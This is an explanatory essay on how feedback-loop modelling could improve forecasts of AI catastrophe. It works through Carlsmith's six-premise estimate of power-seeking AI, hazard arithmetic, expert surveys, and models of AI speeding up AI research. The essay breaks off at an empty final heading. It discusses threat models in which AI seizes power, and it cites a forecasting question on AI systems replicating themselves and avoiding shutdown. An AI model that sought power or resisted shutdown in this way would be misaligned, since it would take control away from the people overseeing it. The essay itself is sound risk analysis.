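# What feedback-loop modeling can and cannot add to forecasts of AI risk

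## Static forecasts, stocks, flows and feedback loops

A forecast of AI risk estimates how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, usually by some date. Many of these forecasts are static, meaning the forecaster fixes probabilities or trends at the start and nothing that happens within the forecast changes them. Expert panels, whose members each state a probability, mostly work this way too. A feedback model follows several quantities through time, such as AI capability, the number of accidents and the strictness of the law, and recalculates each one as the others change. Engineers and social scientists have built such models since the 1950s. The most disputed is World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*.

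### A static forecast: Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that model the world well enough to predict the effects of holding power. He broke the risk into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones hold.

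| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
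| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5%. The 40% in the fifth row can look high beside that result because it is the chance of disempowerment in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage.

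These numbers are out of date, because Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future. He attached no date to that figure, so the two don't measure quite the same thing. He was also unsure of his original total, which ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he put low-end and high-end values into all six premises.

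*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, puts the calculation online with a slider for each premise, so readers who disagree with his inputs can change them. They can also load the estimates of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked to comment. The reviewers' median answer is 9.15%, with a very wide spread, and a few of them were reluctant to accept the breakdown into six premises.

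The online version has a further control, which replaces each single probability with a range of values. As the ranges widen, the median result for Carlsmith's own numbers drops from 5% to about 0.75%. That looks like good news, but it is an artefact of multiplying. The mean hardly moves, and the mean is what answers the question "how probable is catastrophe?" For two uncertain quantities x and y,

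E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E stands for the mean and cov, the covariance, measures how far the two tend to be high or low together. The online model treats the six inputs as independent, so the covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Real errors probably do go together: someone who underrates one premise may well underrate the next. In that case the covariance is positive and the true mean is higher than the one the model gives.

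None of these controls makes the forecast react to anything. Carlsmith did expect a good number of warning shots (AI incidents short of catastrophe, but visible and alarming enough that they might change policy or behaviour), and part of the 35% he left for the fourth premise being false comes from the chance that the world responds to them adequately. But he folded that judgement into a single number. Each premise depends only on the ones above it, and the list doesn't represent time. If an accident in one year led to a strict law three years later, the multiplication would not account for it, and Carlsmith would have to revise the figure by hand.

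### Stocks, flows and loops in a shower

A feedback model has to represent the reaction explicitly. Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, the best-known method for doing so, held that this takes only two kinds of variable. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like the water in a bathtub, and a flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls. Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, compares them to a company's accounts, where the balance sheet lists stocks and the profit and loss statement lists the flows that changed them. He also counts nonphysical quantities as stocks, such as a person's reputation, with good and bad actions as the flow.

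Feedback begins when the level of a stock affects its own flow. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst trained by Forrester, gives an example in her essay *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997, reprinted in Nonprofit Quarterly). She once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the tap. The tap's setting is a stock, since it stays where the last turn left it, and the turning is a flow. A bather who feels cold water turns the tap towards hot, then turns it less as the water warms. This is a balancing loop, a chain of causes that counteracts the change that started it. If the bather mistakes the cold tap for the hot one, feeling cold water makes them open the tap further, which makes the water colder still. This is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies the change that started it. The minute that water spends in the pipe is a delay, the time between a cause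 and its effect.

With numbers, the shower becomes a simulation. Say the bather wants 38°C and the tap starts at 18°C. Every 30 seconds the bather compares the water with the target and moves the setting by half the gap:

new setting = old setting + 0.5 × (38 − temperature felt)

With a delay of one minute, the temperature felt is the setting of a minute ago instead of the current one.

| Minutes | Temperature felt, no delay | Tap setting, one-minute delay | Temperature felt, one-minute delay |
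|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 33.0 | 38.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| 3 | 37.7 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| 4 | 37.9 | 33.0 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 38.0 | 26.8 | 33.0 |
| 6 | 38.0 | 34.3 | 26.8 |

At two minutes the delayed shower feels perfect and the bather stops turning. By then the tap is set to 53 degrees, and scalding water is already in the pipe. The swings shrink in this case, to a second peak of about 46 degrees. With a 90-second delay and everything else the same, they grow. The setting climbs to 63 degrees, falls to 8, and would then reach 74 if the tap turned that far. A more patient bather, who closes only a tenth of the gap each time, reaches 38 degrees with the same 90-second delay without overshooting, though it takes many minutes. The length of a delay is therefore little help in predicting the swings unless one also knows how fast the rest of the loop moves.

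Every simulation of this kind repeats the same few operations. The computer reads the current stocks, works out each flow from them by the rules the modeller has written, and then updates every stock:

stock at next step = stock now + (inflow − outflow) × length of step

The simulation then moves forward one time step and repeats the calculation. The steps must be short compared with the system's delays and how fast it changes, or the stepping can produce swings that the real system would not have.

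System dynamics, the method of simulating stocks, flows, loops and delays, began with calculations done by hand. In the mid-1950s, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their Kentucky appliance plants rose and fell in a three-year cycle. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester describes ruling notebook columns for inventories, employees and orders, then using the firm's own policies to work out the following week's hiring. He found that employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant.

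### The same parts in AI development

In a stock-and-flow model, the capability of the best AI systems is a stock, and research progress is the flow that raises it. If AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI systems, greater capability speeds up research, which raises capability further, so the loop is reinforcing. Carlsmith points out that such loops can peter out rather than explode, and that anyone who assumes an explosion needs to give a reason for it.

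Society's response to AI incidents forms a balancing loop. More capable systems in wider use cause a serious incident, companies recall products, legislators pass laws, and developers then deploy more slowly or carefully, which makes the next incident less likely. Carlsmith calls these "corrective feedback loops" and thinks they could be enough to avert catastrophe, though he lists several ways they could fail, including being too slow. Suppose a law takes two years to pass after the incident that prompts it. If capability doubles every ten years, it grows about 15% in that time. If it doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold, and the law regulates systems that are long out of date. Meadows writes that the significance of a delay depends on how fast the system being controlled is changing, and that delay leads to overshoot and collapse where crossing a threshold causes irreversible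 damage. The loops in an AI risk model may include such a threshold.

### What a diagram leaves out

Modellers usually sketch loops like these as causal loop diagrams before they simulate anything. In a causal loop diagram, arrows join named quantities. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and a loop with an even number (or none) is reinforcing. For example, more capability brings more incidents (plus), more incidents bring more regulation (plus), and more regulation slows capability (minus). That loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing.

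The diagram has no numbers, so it cannot show how the loop will behave. The shower that adjusts smoothly, the one that settles after some swings and the one that swings ever more widely all have the same arrows and signs. Real models are even harder to read by eye. Forrester says nobody can predict the behaviour of a model with just five stocks by studying its diagram or equations.

Forrester's own example comes from a model of a city, to which he added a job-training programme that was free and worked perfectly. Unemployment in the model went up, and it took him a day to find out why. Businesses had stopped training people themselves, which cancelled about half of the benefit. The extra skilled workers could not all find skilled jobs, and enough of them dropped back into the unskilled pool to cancel nearly another half. The programme also attracted unemployed people from other cities. When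 Forrester showed the result to advisers from Boston business and politics, one of them remarked that Detroit had the country's best job training and its fastest-rising unemployment. That is some evidence that the mechanism is real, but it is thin support for the sizes Forrester gave the three effects, and the conclusion depends on them. Running a simulation reliably shows what its assumptions imply, but not whether they are true.

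### From yearly hazard to total risk

A simulation produces a path through time, and a risk forecast needs a probability. The link between the two is the hazard: the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. To avoid catastrophe over n years, the world has to get through every one of them, so the chances of getting through multiply, and the total risk is whatever remains:

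P = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ is the first year's hazard, h₂ the second's, and so on. Ten years at 1% give 9.6%. The total falls short of 10% because each later hazard applies only to the worlds that have made it that far.

Different sequences of annual hazards can give the same total in the formula, so a total like Carlsmith's doesn't determine how the risk is spread over time. A 5% risk over fifty years could come from a steady hazard of about 0.1% a year, or from forty years of no danger followed by ten at about 0.5% a year. These two futures leave very different amounts of time to respond.

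If the hazard starts at 1% and grows by a fifth each year, the ten-year total rises to 23%. If a new law halves the hazard from the sixth year on, the total is 15.5%, and if the same law arrives two years later, it is 17.8%. All of these are still static forecasts, because the forecaster chose the date of the law in advance. The law is exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the model. In a feedback model it would be endogenous, meaning the model would calculate it. An incident would occur in some year of the run, public concern would build, and the law would follow after a delay. The law would arrive earlier in some runs than in others, and in some it would never arrive.

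When the hazard differs between runs, a modeller should combine the yearly hazards within each run before averaging the totals across runs. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year for fifty years. The two cases have total risks of zero and 63.6%, which average to 31.8%. Averaging the hazards first gives 1% a year and a total of 39.5%, which is too high because it keeps the hazard fixed at 1%. Each year without a catastrophe makes the harmless case more likely, so the average hazard should fall over time.

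## Finding the reactions a static forecast leaves out

A modeller can find the missing reactions by going through a static forecast one probability at a time. For each one, the modeller asks who would act differently if it rose or fell, and whether their action would change another term in the forecast soon enough to matter. Asking these questions about three of Carlsmith's premises yields candidates like the ones below.

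| Term in the forecast | Who might react, and how | What the reaction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems become affordable | Investors see progress and put more money into development | The systems arrive sooner |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | Researchers move into safety work | The extra difficulty shrinks |
| Deployed systems cause serious damage | Legislators restrict deployment | Further damage becomes less likely |
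| Deployed systems cause serious damage | A rival state decides that AI is a powerful weapon, and hurries | Further damage becomes more likely |

The same event triggers the last two reactions, which push in opposite directions. A modeller who includes only the law has therefore assumed a good outcome.

People react to what they can see, which may differ from the true risk. If a developer conceals a near-miss, nobody outside the company reacts to the increased danger. After several years without an incident, developers may cut back on testing, even if they were just lucky. So each row also needs a note of what evidence reaches the people who react, and how late.

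Whether a reaction comes soon enough depends on its delay and on how long the term it affects can still change. A law that takes three years to pass could matter a great deal in a forecast that runs to 2070, but in a forecast of the next two years it matters only if developers change course because they expect it.

### Five years with and without a reaction

Suppose a static forecast has the yearly hazard doubling each year, from 1% in year 1 to 16% in year 5, which gives a total risk of 28%. Now suppose a serious AI incident happens in year 2.

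| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| Regulation stops the rise from year 3 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Regulation comes a year later | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 21% |
| The incident speeds up a race | 1% | 2% | 6% | 18% | 54% | 66% |

Prompt regulation halves the total from 28%, and a year's delay removes half of that reduction. If regulation came another year later, it would hold the hazard at 16%, the level it reaches without regulation, so the total would again be 28%. In the bottom row, the incident convinces rivals that the technology is worth getting first, so the hazard triples each year instead of doubling.

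The sign and timing of the reaction matter more here than the exact starting numbers. Halving every hazard in the top row gives a total of 15%, and doubling every one gives 51%, a narrower range than the one between prompt regulation and a race. This no longer holds when people disagree about the starting numbers by much more than a factor of two. If every hazard were a tenth as large, even a race would bring the total to only 8%, so a forecaster who starts from those smaller hazards and one who starts from the table will disagree mostly about the starting numbers.

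A reaction can change the forecast even when its direction is unknown, because the two possibilities may not cancel out. In this example, a race adds 38 percentage points to the 28% total, while prompt regulation removes only 14. If the two are equally likely, the average total is 40%. Regulation would have to be about 73% likely to bring the average back down to 28%.

### Do forecasters already count the reactions?

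Experienced forecasters can reasonably reply that they already know accidents lead to laws and rivals race each other, and that they allowed for both in their forecasts. If they did, a feedback model adds calculations but no new information. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, has collected the best evidence on this because it asks forecasters for their reasons as well as their numbers.

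The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The researchers asked the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. For many questions, they described alternative scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. They defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period.

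| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The reply is at least partly right, because the forecasters described feedback loops in their written reasons without calling them that. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which is an argument about delay. Some forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, which is a balancing loop.

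But the medians don't show how much weight the experts gave these reactions. In the rapid scenario, the medians imply a hazard of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. This drop could mean that the experts expect society to bring AI under control, that they think a world still unharmed in 2050 was probably one of the safer ones all along, or that they simply chose round numbers. These explanations have very different implications for anyone deciding whether to work on regulation.

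The survey also covered two other possible parts of a loop. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage (the superforecasters' median was 70%, the public's 35%). Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. To link these forecasts, a modeller would need to know how much an incident raises the chance of a restriction, and how much a restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe. Some forecasters who expected restrictions to come late thought companies would restrain themselves voluntarily instead, so this reaction by companies may weaken the reaction by governments.

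Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction in the survey because Anthropic had already released both models. A yes-or-no question can miss a reaction that takes an unexpected form.

An older project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a closer view of what forecasters were thinking. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and eleven experts in relevant fields who were concerned about it. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued and forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least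 a million years. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

The two sides' main disagreements included how well society would respond to danger. Some sceptics stressed that people would act to stop a visibly threatening technology. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of those six cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. One of them, who moved from 21% to 18%, admitted having largely left regulation out of the original estimate. Yet the concerned participants often expected particular policies to change their minds very little, which Rosenberg and colleagues regard as inconsistent.

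This evidence shows that a careful expert can leave out an important reaction, and that readers of the final number have no way of noticing. It doesn't show that forecasters generally ignore reactions, because it comes from only three people. One of the others said that the response had exceeded expectations that were already fairly high, but a forecaster who had counted the reactions properly could also be pleasantly surprised.

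A modeller who takes a hazard estimate from an expert and then adds a regulatory loop may count the regulation twice, because the expert may have already allowed for it. It is safer to ask the expert for two estimates, one of the hazard if everyone carried on as they are and one of the hazard the expert expects.

### Conditional forecasts, a halfway method

A conditional forecast makes part of this reasoning visible. The forecaster estimates the risk twice, once supposing that some earlier event happens and once supposing that it doesn't. The two answers have to agree with the overall forecast:

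P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + (1 − P(event)) × P(catastrophe if no event)

The adversarial collaboration produced dozens of these. The table gives the concerned group's medians for four possible reactions to AI. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows may not fit the formula exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk by 2100 if it does | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
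|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 22% |
| US government implements at least five of twelve listed AI policies | 36% | 18% | 28% |
| US regulation requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% |
| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5% | 25% | 21% |

The last row looks odd because few people think public concern makes AI more dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants were treating each event as evidence about what the world would be like in 2030, not as a cause of risk. Widespread concern would suggest that AI had done something alarming. Their own example is regulation, which may reduce the risk even though its passage is a bad sign.

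A modeller who estimates the effect of a warning shot by comparing worlds that had one with worlds that did not can get the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be the dangerous kind, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, or the fairly safe kind, with a 2% risk. A warning shot happens in half of the dangerous worlds and in 5% of the safe ones. Wherever it happens, people respond and cut the risk by a quarter, to 30% or 1.5%. The average risk is then 27% in the worlds that had a warning shot and 15% in those that did not, because warning shots happen mostly in dangerous worlds. The comparison makes warning shots appear to raise the risk, although they lowered it everywhere they occurred.

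The institute's own results on warning shots seem to conflict. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which earlier events would change their estimates of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, on which eight superforecasters made forecasts. They scored each question by its value of information, which combines how much an answer would change a forecaster's estimate with how likely that answer is. Among questions about events by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from existing forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question covered both large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response to them.

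One warning shot in that study was AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life by 2030, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with such an event as without one.

The adversarial collaboration asked about "escalating warning shots" by 2030. This meant that AI would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and a second disaster at least ten times as large would follow within three years. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 17% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. These participants mostly thought that such disasters would push governments and developers to take the danger seriously.

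So a warning shot raised the estimated risk in one study and lowered it in the other. The difference may be real, since a society might respond better to mass deaths than to a gradual loss of rights, but it may also be noise. Only four to six experts answered each question in the conditional-trees study. In the collaboration, the concerned group's 17% came from forecasts on which participants spent about an hour, and these ranged from 6% to 90%. When the same group had spent about ten minutes on the question, its median was 37%. The extra time was enough to change whether the group thought a warning shot would raise or lower the risk, and that direction mattered most in the five-year example. The sceptics' median went up in both versions, to 0.3% in the quick one and 1.3% in the longer one.

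Forecasters can learn more about cause and effect by asking about actions that people could choose to take. The forecasting platform Metaculus did this with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, in a workshop that combined scenarios for 2030 with forecasts to find the policies that would most reduce the risk.

Even then, a conditional forecast captures only part of what a feedback model does. An incident in early 2027 and one in late 2030 both count as "by 2030", although a one-year delay changed the result by seven percentage points in the five-year example. Ten yes-or-no events also have 1,024 possible combinations, and Rosenberg and colleagues asked for forecasts on only one event at a time. A conditional tree can put events in order, but it can't loop back to an earlier event. If incidents lead to a law that reduces incidents, the forecaster has to ask about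 incidents again at the next date. These questions also settle little of the underlying disagreement. The best question the collaboration found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

Conditional forecasts are more useful for checking a finished feedback model than for setting its links. The modeller can run the simulation many times, group the runs by whether they had an early warning shot, and compare the share of each group that ends in catastrophe with the forecasters' answers. The comparison is fair because both the simulated shares and the forecasts reflect what a warning shot causes as well as what it is evidence of.

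### Harms that accumulate

The forecasts above all concern whether a definite catastrophic event happens by some date. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this misses one way AI could ruin civilisation. She calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanent decline. In what she calls "accumulative" risk, a series of smaller harms gradually weakens society's ability to recover, until a further shock, which may itself be modest, causes an irreversible collapse.

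Her argument uses systems analysis, which Forrester and Meadows helped develop. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected systems, grows as its effects reinforce each other, and may push the whole system past a threshold. She illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which personalised propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have worsened together. Some of the loops are specific enough to model, such as one in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

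Another example with invented numbers shows how this affects a forecast. Society's resilience is a stock that starts at 100 points and can recover by up to 8 points a year. Five kinds of AI harm each remove 2 points a year. Any four of them together do no lasting damage, so a forecaster who considers the harms separately will correctly find each one harmless. All five together remove 10 points a year, and resilience falls to 60 after twenty years. A shock worth 70 points, which society would have survived at the start, would then be fatal. If a weakened society also recovers more slowly, say by 8% of its remaining resilience each year, resilience drops below 60 in the thirteenth year and reaches zero in the twenty-first.

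A forecast of a single decisive event can go wrong here in at least two ways. First, people may not count the collapse as an AI catastrophe if the final shock is a war or a financial crisis that AI did not start. A similar problem arose in the 2026 survey, where the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid. Forecasters who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave a lower share treated the other dangers as separate. Second, each harm may be too small to alarm anyone. A balancing loop that depends on a shocking incident would then never start, and a model with only that loop would make society look safer than it is.

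The argument is weakest on recovery. Societies often learn from small harms, fixing what broke and preparing for the next failure. If damage speeds up recovery in this way, harms need not accumulate, but if it slows recovery, they accumulate faster and faster. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis therefore depends on which effect damage has, and she does not measure it. She offers a thought experiment and does not try to estimate where the thresholds lie. Irreversible collapse is also a much stronger claim than lasting decline.

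Researchers outside AI use similar frameworks for what they call structural or systemic risk. A 2025 Cascade Institute report, summarised by the World Academy of Art and Science, argues that fast events trigger a crisis only because slow stresses have already worn down a system's resilience. It lists 14 such stresses acting on nine vital global systems. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* lists four "structural forces": technological acceleration, geostrategic shifts, climate change and demographic bifurcation. A modeller can use either list to look for missing stocks, but will have to find the rates and delays elsewhere.

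## Modelling how AI progress and safety research affect each other

Carlsmith put a 40% chance on safe AI systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. A static forecast might instead give a probability that "alignment succeeds", where alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Either way, a single fixed number doesn't show how two opposing effects change over time. AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable, while safety research makes a system of any given capability less dangerous. The hazard rises when the first effect is faster and falls when the second is.

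Suppose the hazard is 1% a year. Growing capability doubles it every year and safety research halves it every year, so it stays at 1%. From year 3, AI systems double the speed of whatever research they help with.

| AI speeds up | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of research, or neither | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Only capability research | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
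| Only safety research | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 2.8% |

The technical problem of alignment is equally hard in every row. To estimate the probability that it gets solved in time, a forecaster needs to know how much AI helps capabilities research and how much it helps safety research.

### AI speeds up AI research

AI progress that speeds up AI research forms a reinforcing loop, which raises the hazard unless safety research keeps up. This loop already operates to some extent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI carried out on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026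 to 26% by August.

Most models of the loop start from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. A lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. When β is above zero, a research staff of constant size improves the software by a smaller percentage each year.

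As long as humans do the research, E is exogenous. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. Below 1, the loop still speeds up research at first, but growth then slows. The table shows how many months each successive doubling of software quality takes if the first takes 4.5 months.

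| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 (λ = 0.8, β = 1) | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 30 |
| r = 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 23 |
| r = 1.39 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 14 |

The bottom row uses Chan and colleagues' averages of estimates for three fields of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). With these values, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. But the evidence for an r above 1 is weak. The three central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which some economists rule out. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months.

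Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the apparent software gains may have depended on it, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

### Which terms researchers have measured

Those values of r apply after full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the present, when AI does only part of the work. It multiplies three terms, and the loop sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

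| Term | Estimate | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency, divided by growth of research effort | About 1 (both roughly triple each year) | Estimates of efficiency growth run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year; nobody outside the developers knows how much they spend on running AI researchers |
| Capability gained from greater efficiency | 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain | The best measured of the three |
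| Research effort gained from greater capability | Perhaps 9% per index point | Almost none |

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single capability score published by the research group Epoch AI. With the first two terms at 1 and 6.5, the last has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point of capability must raise research productivity by about 15%. After a period in which Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, its staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, a little over half of the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high but that the gain per point is rising.

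In the growth equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks.

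Each condition has its own version of r, with the threshold again at 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92, in logarithms) divided by that of research staff (0.86), so a small revision to either could put it below 1. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. Nearly half of it comes from a single input, the speed at which AI becomes more efficient. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for this input produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

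Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the loop over time, holding computing power fixed. The results depend heavily on r and on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over. The paper's guess is a 60% chance that the loop compresses more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That concern is fair for every model of this loop, because none has data from a period when AI did most of the research.

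### Bottlenecks as the balancing loop

As AI researchers multiply, they compete for whatever remains scarce, and each one achieves less. This is a balancing loop, and the most disputed version of it concerns computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* represents it with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

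pace of progress = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is AI labour, K is computing power (both start at 1), and ρ describes how well one can replace the other. When ρ is negative and K stays fixed, extra labour raises the pace only towards a ceiling. At Forethought's example value of −0.2, a thousand times as much labour makes progress about ten times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it 32 times as fast.

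The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation spreads through the economy, uses a lower value for how well one task can replace another, and Tadepalli applies that value to research tasks. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.64 in the formula above, which lowers the ceiling from 32 to 3 and leaves hardly any room for an explosion.

Researchers have not settled how well labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that an intelligence explosion is impossible with fixed computing power if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at large scale, this obstacle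 mostly disappears. Training runs can also take three months or more, which delays the feedback loop however clever the researchers are.

Partial automation can also cause a brief spurt of growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. If each uses half of the compute and AI reduces one requirement to zero, overall efficiency only doubles, and further growth depends on the process that AI can't improve.

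When AI makes ideas easy to generate, the capacity to test them may become scarce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on a discussion with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, puts checking AI-generated ideas first among the questions for policymakers and science funders. A model could represent untested ideas as a stock that grows whenever AI proposes them faster than anyone can test them. This backlog may be a smaller problem for AI research than for chemistry or medicine, because AI experiments run on computers.

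Judgement may also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI agents will keep improving at whatever benchmarks can measure but remain weaker at major breakthroughs, which depend on research taste. They cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that found AI weak at both taste and execution. But they also cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This bottleneck may therefore be easing.

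### AI speeds up safety research

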